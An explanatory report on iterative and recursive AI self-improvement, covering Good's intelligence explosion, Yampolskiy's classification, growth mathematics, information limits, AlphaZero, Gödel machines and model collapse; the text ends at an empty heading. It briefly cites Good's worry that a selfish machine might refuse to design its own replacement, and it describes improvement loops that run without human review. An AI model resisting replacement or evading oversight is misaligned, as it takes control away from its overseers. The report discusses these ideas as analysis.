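# Iterative and recursive self-improvement in AI, and how fast each can go

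## What do "iterative" and "recursive" self-improvement mean?

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself. Examples include a chess program that learns by playing against copies of itself and a company's language models writing some of the code for the next model. People often divide such processes into two groups. In *iterative* self-improvement, the same method runs repeatedly, usually on fresh data or feedback from outside the system, and people commonly expect slow gains that level off. In *recursive* self-improvement, each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one, and people commonly expect progress to keep accelerating. However, the definitions don't determine how fast either process goes, and the two terms conflate where a system gets its input with whether the thing that does the improving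 also gets better.

### Good's argument

The expectation of runaway progress goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

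Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that a good enough machine could go to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed that engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and then, for a small further percentage, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. A footnote explains that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a weaker claim than the one generally meant today, that AI progress *keeps accelerating* because AI drives it. Good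 thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them.

Good's 1965 passage describes one machine designing a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, spells out the series that would follow, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Such a series might not become an explosion, because each step might be smaller or slower than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap with a "proportionality thesis", which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*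 (2015) as the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next generation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, recast the issue as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Good's argument requires these returns to be high, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee.

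### The parts of an improvement loop

In this report, the *system* is whatever lies inside a chosen boundary, such as a single program or a whole company with its models, staff and computers. The *improver* is the part of the system that finds and applies improvements. When engineers train a neural network, for example, the network gets better, and the improver is the training algorithm together with the engineers who picked it. The *evaluator* scores each proposed change. It may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a model that grades other models' output, an experiment or a person. The *generation time* is how long one turn of the loop takes, from proposing a change, through evaluating it, to producing the next version of the system.

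A new version of a system counts as "better" only according to some evaluator, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, includes this in its definition of self-improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of two programs, one better at chess and the other better at poker. Neither is an improvement on the other until somebody decides how to weigh the two games. Choosing an evaluator is easy for a system that does one job, but it is an open problem for a system that is supposed to become more intelligent in general, because the test would have to measure intelligence above the level of whoever designed the test.

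Two kinds of input can come from beyond the boundary. *Outside information* is data, feedback or experimental results that the system could not compute from what it already holds. The outcome of a drug trial is outside information for any computer that has only read the earlier literature, but a chess program can compute the outcome of a game between two copies of itself by running the game. *Outside resources* are inputs other than information, mainly computers, energy and money. A machine that receives no new data still needs electricity, and a larger computer can speed up its work without adding new facts. Yampolskiy left open whether recursive self-improvement could happen in an isolated system, and he suggested that access to outside information might be a way to regulate its speed.

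### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy sorts self-improving software by how deep the changes go. At the lowest level, *self-modification*, a program changes its own code but keeps the same underlying algorithm and gets no better at anything. Computer viruses do this to disguise their copies, and software companies do it to make their code hard to reverse-engineer.

In *self-improvement*, which Yampolskiy also calls weak self-improvement, the program does perform better. His main example is the genetic algorithm, which makes many variants of a candidate solution, scores them with a fitness function that its designers understand well, and breeds the next batch from the best. The parameters improve, but the overall algorithm is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable. He expects diminishing returns to set in quickly, because the easy gains come early and later ones are rarer and smaller.

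*Recursive self-improvement*, the strong form, requires that the system "gets better at getting better". It can repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different approach, and each new version must be better than the original at optimising future versions. In 2015 Yampolskiy called this a purely theoretical concept with no working example. He also wrote that such a system "is theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns". This is a questionable prediction about how recursive systems would behave, and making it part of the definition would assume an answer to the question of how fast they can improve. Yampolskiy also allows that some upper bound may limit any such system to a finite number of useful rewrites.

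A process can look recursive and still stop producing improvements. An optimising compiler, for example, translates the code that people write into instructions for a machine and makes the resulting program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code. Yampolskiy, who takes the example from the cybernetician Francis Heylighen, supposes that the first round makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more rounds the gain is zero. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The gains run out because compiling itself makes the compiler faster but doesn't give it new ways to optimise code, which it would need to keep improving. Once it has applied its existing methods to its own code, there is little left for it to do.

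Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction for hardware. Almost any system performs better with more memory, a faster processor or a better network connection, but he does not count this as recursive because the system has not become better at improving itself. To meet his definition, it "would have to engineer a faster type of memory" rather than buy more of the existing type. Good had earlier worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". Growth alone would not meet Yampolskiy's definition, because a larger machine is not necessarily a better designer.

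According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky uses the term "non-recursive optimization" when one component optimises another but is not itself improved. Yampolskiy applies the term even to *metalearning*, or "learning to learn", in which a program adjusts its own learning algorithm or selects the best one for a given problem. This is because metalearning usually has an outer procedure that tunes an inner one, while only the people who wrote the outer procedure tune it.

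Toby Walsh (2016) based an objection to Good on this same gap between the improver and the thing improved. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, he argued that believers in an intelligence explosion confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at the task. Deep learning, for example, had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but that progress had not improved deep learning itself, which people had improved through their own hard work. He added that people also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a machine superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research, though he conceded that this was probably Walsh's strongest objection, since nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in the required way.

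Walsh's point holds for a speech recogniser, which cannot work on its own training algorithm. It is weaker for a system that writes software, because such a system can get better at writing the software used in AI research. The objection still partly applies, because a system can be good at some parts of AI research without being good at the parts that decide how fast the research goes.

### Two contrasts in one pair of words

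Other writers define "recursive" differently. Forethought uses the term "very inclusively" and applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work. Chen and colleagues complain that authors use the field's vocabulary "loosely and inconsistently", and they mainly distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by how the system is evaluated. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. This process converges, and outsiders can check how well it worked. *Open-ended recursive self-improvement* also changes the criteria or the mechanism for improvement, with no fixed external standard, so in principle nothing keeps it on course. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind.

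This does not match Yampolskiy's scheme. Suppose a program rewrites its own method of searching for improvements and keeps whichever version scores highest on a fixed set of tests. If each version is better than the last at finding improvements, the program is recursive under Yampolskiy's scheme. It is harder to classify under Chen and colleagues' scheme, because its search method changes, as in the open-ended kind, but its tests stay fixed, as in the bounded kind. Whether a system "achieved recursive self-improvement" can therefore depend on which definition is used.

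None of these works defines "iterative" as the counterpart of "recursive", and the two words are not natural opposites anyway. Good's series of machines is iterated too. A serviceable convention takes *iterative self-improvement* to mean repeated improvement by a method that stays the same, usually on information from outside the system, and *recursive self-improvement* to mean improvement that also makes the system better at producing further improvements. The word "usually" marks the trouble. Where the information comes from is one contrast, and whether the improver changes is another, and they combine freely:

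| | The improver stays the same | The improver itself gets better |
|---|---|---|
| **Information from inside the system** | A program learns a board game by playing against itself | A program rewrites its own search method and keeps the versions that do best on fixed tests |
| **Information from outside the system** | Engineers retrain a language model, by the same recipe, on newly written human text | An AI laboratory uses its models to help build their successors, and learns from new experiments and users |

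The popular contrast is between a model that has to wait for more data from the outside world (bottom left of this table) and an isolated program that rewrites itself (top right). The other two cells get less attention. The self-playing program has a fixed method and takes in no outside information once it has the rules, so it is iterative on one criterion and self-sufficient on the other. The laboratory has an improver that changes from year to year, and it also consumes very large amounts of data, experimental results and chips. The AI industry is in this last cell, which neither half of the popular contrast describes.

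### Why neither definition fixes a speed

The convention above mentions neither the size of a gain nor the time it takes. A fixed method could produce large improvements in a day if good data and enough computers arrived quickly, and a recursive one could need a decade per turn. Even without the clock, the sizes of the gains can follow very different patterns. Walsh gives a simple case: if each generation improves by only half as much as the last one did, the system can go on improving forever and never get beyond twice its original intelligence. With a starting level of 1, the gains are

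1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so that the total approaches 2 and stays below it.

Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, eventually passes any number, although each term is smaller than the last. He is right about the mathematics, but the example gives little support to the idea of an explosion, because the series grows so slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to get past 10. If each term stood for one generation of machines and each generation took a month, that would be more than a thousand years. An argument that self-improvement will not stop therefore doesn't show that it will be fast.

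Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson ran into the same difficulty in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Yudkowsky insisted there that "recursion" does not simply mean accelerating growth. He had in mind a change in the form of an equation. Without recursion, the level of capability y depends only on the time that has passed, y = F(t). With recursion, the *rate* of improvement depends on the level already reached:

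dy/dt = F(y).

How capability grows depends on the function F, which describes how much progress per unit of time a system of capability y can make. If F is flat, capability grows linearly. If F is proportional to y, growth is exponential, as with 2^t. If F is y², the solution that starts from 1 is 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Walsh uses 2^t and 1/(1 − t) to distinguish exponential growth, which is always finite, from hyperbolic growth, which has a true mathematical singularity; many people who speak of a technological "singularity" argue only for the exponential kind. Yudkowsky said that such a process can sit in a bottleneck "for a billion years" if F is flat or bounded, and that this is why self-optimising compilers do not improve explosively. Hanson replied that it was then an open question which AI systems, if any, would have an F that avoids such a bottleneck.

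Whether progress looks explosive also depends on how it is measured. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Anyone forecasting explosive progress therefore has to specify what is growing, whether test scores, the length of tasks a system can complete or the amount of research it gets done, and explain why that quantity matters.

### One program or a whole laboratory

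Good's machine and Yampolskiy's compiler suggest a single program that rewrites its own code. Yampolskiy calls this *direct* recursive self-improvement, in which the system is responsible for all modifications. In *indirect* recursive self-improvement, several parties share the work, such as an AI program and a human scientist, or several collaborating AI systems. In 2015 he thought a limited version already existed, since computer scientists were building better AI software with software tools that kept improving. He hesitated to call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves stayed the same.

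An AI laboratory today is an indirect loop of this sort. Its models write code and propose experiments, its researchers set the goals and choose among the proposals, and its computers run the experiments and train the next model. People check more of this work in some cases than in others. Chen and colleagues describe a scale of human oversight. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, changes are scored automatically and people audit the results. At the other end, the loop generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

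A laboratory's cell in the table depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the model alone, every idea that a researcher contributes is outside information. If it is the whole company, the researchers are part of the improver, and the outside information consists of new data, experimental results and what customers do with the product. The boundary also determines what "self" refers to. Yampolskiy notes that a recursive system might replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, which makes it hard to say what has improved itself, and he suggests that such a system is building a different system with the same goals. That description is true of a laboratory, where each new model is a separate artefact and the organisation that builds them persists from one to the next.

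The laboratory also blurs Yampolskiy's distinction between buying memory and inventing a better kind. Suppose a company sells access to its models and spends the income on more computers. The purchase alone doesn't change the improver. But if the new computers run experiments that uncover better training methods, the purchase has made the company faster at improving its models. J. Storrs Hall, whose work Yampolskiy reviews, thought an AI would improve fastest by deliberately taking this route. It could earn money through useful work and buy better hardware and software, because it could not hope to compete with a specialist such as the chipmaker Intel by tinkering with itself.

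The two kinds of loop therefore run at quite different speeds. A program that edits its own code can compile and test a new version in minutes, if it has tests it can run by itself. A laboratory has to wait weeks or months for training runs, and it also has to wait for experiments, for people to make decisions and for suppliers to deliver chips. Speeding up any one of these doesn't shorten the wait for the others.

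## Can a system learn anything new without outside information?

Several mathematical arguments limit which facts about the outside world an isolated system can discover, because no computation can produce more information than went into it. Most of these arguments are correct as mathematics. They hardly limit how skilled the system can become or how quickly, although they seem to rule out self-improvement.

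### Tossing coins and factoring numbers

The best-known argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose that X influences Y, and that somebody computes Z from Y without looking at X again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Therefore, no computation on Y can produce a Z that holds more information about X than Y does.

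If a coin of unknown bias lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 60%, with a 95% margin of error from about 50% to 70%. A computer could analyze those 100 results for a century without narrowing that margin. Simulating a billion tosses of a 60% coin wouldn't narrow it either, because the results would only reproduce the estimate used in the simulation. Halving the margin requires another 300 tosses of the real coin.

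The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, and they are determined by the number alone. In the sense of the inequality, anyone who has the number already has complete information about its factors. Yet most people have to work to find them. Trying the primes in order reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt, and no known method can factor numbers several hundred digits long in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The inequality holds for both the coin and the factors, but only the coin's bias is outside information.

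Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer can always work out the factors from the number, but they are hidden from an observer with limited computing power, and cryptography depends on this difference. A pseudorandom generator, for example, uses a fixed rule to expand a short secret key into a long string of digits. In the classical sense, the string holds no more information than the key and the rule. But as far as anyone knows, a good generator's output looks truly random to anyone without the key who has only a feasible amount of computing time.

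Most learning mixes the two cases. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher has a hidden rule that answers yes or no for every whole number. The learner knows that the rule adds up some of the number's last three binary digits and checks whether the total is odd, but doesn't know which digits. That leaves eight possible rules. Once the teacher has provided outside information by answering for 3 and 5, the learner can work out the answer for 6 without asking. If the learner asks about 1, 2 and 4 instead, those three answers identify the rule, and the learner can then answer for every number without the teacher. A system that depends on outside information may therefore need very little of it.

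A system sometimes needs outside information, even if only a little. Lu imagines a person who privately chooses one of two goals, while everything the system can observe is the same either way. No amount of reasoning guarantees that the system will pursue the right goal, but a truthful one-bit message is enough.

### Mahoney's bound

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney tried to define what a program could gain by rewriting itself in isolation. In an email quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he wrote that recursive self-improvement, as he meant it, "does not make use of external information not available at the start". He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution, though a book on how to write books might count.

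Yampolskiy formalizes self-improvement as an endless sequence of programs, starting with P₁, in which each program prints another that does better on the same goal. A goal is a function that scores a program's output, and a program has the goal if its score keeps rising with running time. Mahoney then asks how the *algorithmic complexity* of these programs grows. This is also called Kolmogorov complexity (K), and it is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

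The answer follows from how the series comes about. Anyone who has P₁ can run it to get P₂, run P₂ to get P₃, and stop at the n-th program. A complete description of Pₙ therefore needs only P₁, a short instruction to repeat the step, and the number n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms.

Ignoring smaller terms, the millionth program in the series needs only about 20 more bits of description than the first. Yampolskiy infers from this that only a very limited gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. His conclusion is right if "knowledge" means facts that nobody could derive from the first program. For example, no program in the series can contain the result of an experiment unless the first program contained that result or it could be derived from that program.

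But the length of a description is a poor measure of skill. A comment on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a post answering a similar argument, gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero has nearly the same algorithmic complexity after one game as after 10²⁰ games, because the same source code produces both versions and only the number of games differs. Yet only the second version can already play Go well. Algorithmic complexity doesn't count running time, so it is almost the same for a strong player as for the code that would train one.

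A more complex program is also not generally a better one. Another commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and computes the curve. The second program is shorter and predicts better. A self-improving system could make many changes of this kind while becoming less complex.

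Mahoney conceded in the email that his definition did not distinguish recursive self-improvement from any simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would improve with more time to run. His bound therefore applies to deterministic computation in general. It gives no reason to think that a program rewriting its own code runs out of gains sooner than any other long calculation.

### What self-revision cannot compute

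Lu looks at which problems a program could ever solve, whereas Mahoney measured the length of a program. Let A be a fixed source of information, such as a database, that a system may consult for answers (Lu calls it a "resource"). The class C(A) contains every yes-or-no problem about whole numbers that some program with access to A can solve correctly in every case. Lu proves that if a system revises itself using only computation and A, any problem that the system as a whole ends up solving was already in C(A).

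The proof works by simulation. A single fixed program can store the entire system as data, including its problem solver, evaluator and improver. It carries out each revision in turn and runs the final solver, so it solves the same problem as the system. This holds however often the system rewrites its improver, or the improver of its improver, because each rewrite is one more step in the simulation. It follows that no system of this kind can solve the *halting problem* for programs that use A, which is to tell, for every such program, whether it will eventually stop.

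This limit is real but very distant. C(A) includes everything solvable in principle, with no restriction on time or memory. If an ordinary computer could work out the answers in A itself, then C(A) is the class of all computable problems. A beginner's chess program and the strongest one in the world both stay inside that class. Lu states that the theorem "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement" and doesn't limit the rate of improvement either. He gives the example of a system that works out the answers to a problem that is slow to solve, one by one, and stores them in a table. The range of questions it can quickly answer grows forever, but the system never leaves C(A).

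The theorem also does not separate closed systems from open ones in the way a sceptic of self-improvement would need. Any finite amount of data could be written into a program's code, so finite data cannot take a system beyond C(A). The same limit therefore applies to a model trained on a very large collection of human text and to a program that receives no outside data. To get beyond C(A), a system would need continuing access to answers that no program using A could compute.

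Lu also ran an experiment that shows how much can change inside the class. Programs had to learn a rule from a teacher, as in the three-digit example but with up to twelve digits, and one of them could revise its own way of choosing questions. Halfway through, the kinds of input that came up most often changed. After that, the self-revising program had settled the answers to about 50% of the inputs it was likely to meet, averaged over the questioning, compared with 9% for a program whose method was frozen. However, a standard method that picked the most useful question at each step reached 53% in about a ninth of the computing time, so self-revision was an inefficient way to get the gain.

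### Was the first program already as smart?

There is also an informal argument that self-improvement is impossible, which Yampolskiy presents as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, but solves it after modifying its own code. The original program made the modification, so the modification was part of its way of solving the problem. The original program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. By this argument, a system that can build a smarter system must already be as smart.

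The argument fails because it uses "can solve" in two senses. At first it means that the program can solve the problem in its current form, and later that it can solve it eventually by any route, including building something else first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program needs ten hours to factor a number of a certain size, but could spend 100 hours writing a successor that needs one minute. Only the successor could factor one number within an hour. Factoring 1,000 numbers would take the original 10,000 hours directly, or about 117 hours if it built the successor first. These results don't contradict each other, and the time saved is what people mean by an improvement.

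A comment under *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* makes the same point about two successive AIs. Once the second AI exists, it is odd to say that the first did whatever the second does, by building it. The commenter grants that no AI can build a successor that knows how a hidden coin flip landed. But a successor can draw conclusions that the first AI had the evidence for but hadn't reached, just as someone can learn the axioms of mathematics without knowing all the theorems.

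### How search makes information usable

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, quantifies this difference. He is sceptical of an intelligence explosion and is best read as a critic of models that learn only from their own output, which tend to lose diversity when nothing outside corrects them. Even so, the revised version of his argument doesn't rest on the data-processing inequality. He accepts that the inequality sets an upper limit, but holds that it doesn't help distinguish a good method from a bad one when both are below that limit.

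His *accessible information* is the most that any procedure within a computing budget b can extract about an unknown M from fixed data D. A larger budget can only raise it or leave it unchanged, and it never exceeds I(M; D), the total that the data hold. Zenil's example is a row of n positions with a 1 in a single position and 0 everywhere else. The row as a whole determines where the 1 is. A learner that can inspect only b positions has on average obtained

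log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits about its location. With 1,024 positions, the full answer is worth 10 bits. Inspecting none of them yields nothing, inspecting 256 yields about 2.8 bits on average, and inspecting 512 yields 5.5. The row never changes during the search, and no new data arrive. The learner simply gets to use more of what was there.

A system can therefore keep learning in two ways. It can draw out more consequences of the data it has, by searching further or representing the data differently, or it can make new observations, which raise the limit on what it can learn. Scientists alternate between the two, using a theory to choose a calculation or an experiment and then revising the theory based on the result. A sealed system can only learn in the first way, and how much it learns depends on how much it has left unexplored. Very little is left in the 100 coin tosses,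 because the number of heads already captures all the information the record contains about the bias, whereas an enormous amount turned out to be left in the game of Go.

### Learning from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero are the best-known examples of how far a system can get this way. Each starts with the rules of the game and an untrained neural network. For each position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses this output to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked by itself. The program plays whole games against itself like this, and the rules determine the winner. It then trains the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the final result, and repeats the process with the improved network.

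DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to none. AlphaZero applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training. The learning method stayed the same throughout, so this was iterative self-improvement without outside information.

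Finzi and colleagues point out that the classical theories cannot explain well where the knowledge came from. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so according to those theories the trained network has gained almost no information, though it is large and plays better than any human. They propose a different measure, *epiplexity*, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it roughly by plotting the learner's prediction error during training and taking the area between that curve and its final level. Trivial or purely random data score low because they contain little structure to learn. The measure counts structure of any kind, so a high score does not guarantee that what the learner picked up will help with a particular task.

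Their idea is easiest to see in Conway's *Game of Life*, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rules to every cell. One with limited power does better by learning that certain patterns hold together and travel across the grid, and predicting how they behave when they meet. Nobody wrote those patterns into the rules, and the learner can end up with a longer program than the one that generated the data. Go strategy relates to the rules of Go in a similar way.

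Several things limited what AlphaZero could achieve. It needed a lot of computing power, and DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games for those four hours of training. It also needed an exact simulator, which the rules of the game provided, so it could see where every move led without trying anything in the real world. Skill at a board game also has a limit. Researchers have fully solved checkers, as Yampolskiy notes, and nobody can improve on a perfect solution. The most important limit was the evaluator. Zenil observes that such a program generates nearly all of its own experience but does not decide what counts as winning. Proof checkers play the same role in mathematics, as do measured running times in software, where a model can propose rewrites and timing them shows whether they are faster.

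A language model that trains itself on open-ended tasks often has nothing like the rules of Go to check its answers against. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) examines loops in which one model sets problems, solves them and checks the solutions. According to the paper, these roles can still improve one another even though they draw on the same trained network, because they are different tasks and a weaker judge can sometimes guide a stronger solver. For this to continue, the setter and the judge have to improve along with the solver, which makes the loop much less secure than one based on the rules of Go, which are correct from the start and never need to improve.

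### The Gödel machine

AlphaZero could not change its own learning method. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including its search for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a *proof searcher*. The searcher works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and how to score its success, with computing time counted against the score. It systematically generates pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. If it finds a proof that making a rewrite now leads to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite,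 which may replace the searcher too. New data can help, but some improvements don't need any, because a proof can draw on what the axioms already imply.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite. So a proof has to show that making the present rewrite is worth more than waiting for any later one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the initial searcher, and that the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

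This guarantee requires finding a proof. Trying all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that write proofs. Its speed is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be astronomically large. Yampolskiy judged in 2015 that exhaustive searches of this family are optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

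Faster computers wouldn't remove the other difficulties. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power has to pass over good rewrites whose value it cannot prove. Löb's theorem implies that such a system also cannot prove that everything it proves is true, which makes it hard for a machine to certify a successor that reasons by the same rules.

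Schmidhuber was not worried by the limits of proof, because he thought that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. This seems wrong about how people improve software. An engineer who tries a new training method on a small model and sees fewer errors has a good reason to adopt it, without anything close to a proof. Hardly any advance in machine learning would have met Schmidhuber's standard, because nobody can write down axioms that predict how a large neural network will behave on real text. Yampolskiy cites Nivel and Thórisson, who argue for this reason that self-programming has to proceed by experiment.

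Experiments make self-improvement feasible, but they can't guarantee that a change is sound, because it can pass every test and still contain a fault that the tests don't cover. Yampolskiy worries in particular about faults that do no harm at first, since these are the hardest to detect. They could build up over generations until the system malfunctions or can no longer judge its successors correctly.

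## What happens when AI models train on their own output?

A language model can write text much faster than people can, which makes its output an appealing substitute for outside data when training its successor. But if each model simply learns to imitate the last one's output, quality and variety tend to fall over several generations, a process called *model collapse*. Using a good enough check to select which output goes into training can make the next model better than the one that wrote it.

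### How rare cases disappear

Suppose that one in every thousand documents in a large collection is about a rare disease. A model learns this frequency perfectly and then writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, the successor cannot learn from them that the disease exists, and neither can any later model in the chain. A topic that makes up a tenth of the collection is almost certain to survive, but its share will still drift, perhaps to 9% or 11%, and the next model will learn the new share.

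When each model learns only from the previous model's output, an item's share of that output can drift up or down, but once it reaches zero it stays there. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that if each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the last, a single item eventually makes up all the output. The chance that it will be any given item equals that item's share of the original data. They call the loss of rare cases *early* collapse. In *late* collapse, the output looks little like the original data and usually has much less variety.

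Sampling is only one source of error. A model may also be unable to represent the data exactly, just as a single bell curve can't match data with two peaks. The training procedure may also miss the best fit available. These errors sometimes cancel out, but more often they add up, because each model's training data includes its predecessor's mistakes.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it generate the next 64. They trained the next generation on this output, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training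 on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. It then rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations, which trained without any real articles. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in each round, perplexity rose only slightly, though these models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

Most of the text became more predictable, but the models also produced some text that the original never would have. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

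This experiment found damage within a few generations, but the proof that one item takes over doesn't imply that collapse is fast. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, measure diversity as the chance that two random draws from a model differ. Resampling N items multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N on average, so with 1,000 items per round, it takes about 693 rounds to halve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that with the amount of text that exists, sampling error alone would take trillions of successive models to cause a noticeable total collapse. The faster damage in real networks must come largely from the other errors and from how people generate the text. For example, Shumailov and colleagues used a procedure that searches for highly probable continuations, which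 removes rare ones before chance does.

### Keeping the original data

Many early experiments discarded all existing data after each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to everything that came before. The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the old data, error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When they were added to the old data, error stayed level or fell. The accumulating models also had more data to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data was machine-generated,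 but it still kept error from rising because it stayed the same across generations.

The mathematics is simple for a linear model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the error after the first fit. After n rounds, the expected error is

c · n if new data replace old,

c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate.

After 20 rounds, this is 20c in the first case and about 1.6c in the second, where it can never exceed c · π²/6, or about 1.64c. In the second case, the noise added in round i affects only 1/i of the accumulated data, so it adds c/i² to the squared error.

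Accumulation worked less well in a model that generates pictures of faces. Error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses vanished while major features survived. Keeping all the data also makes the training set grow each round, so training takes more and more computing power.

Some of the dispute that followed was over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error, others only an increase without limit, and others the loss of rare cases. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that runaway error is unlikely in practice, since developers don't discard existing internet data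 after training a model, but that models will lose some rare cases.

Later work supports the worry about rare cases. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on small pictures of clothing, mixing fresh real pictures into each round. Bags started as a rare category, and after six rounds a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, a loss that counting bags alone would have missed. Noise in the synthetic data had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the actual bags less typical.

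According to *Context Collapse* (2026), *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The laboratory then misses out on gains from more data, even if the model doesn't get worse from one generation to the next. The result assumes that synthetic data are added indiscriminately. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another, and attributes the risk of collapse to unstable sources. A model in such a network can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that supplies the data is itself tied to a stable source.

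### How much outside data is enough?

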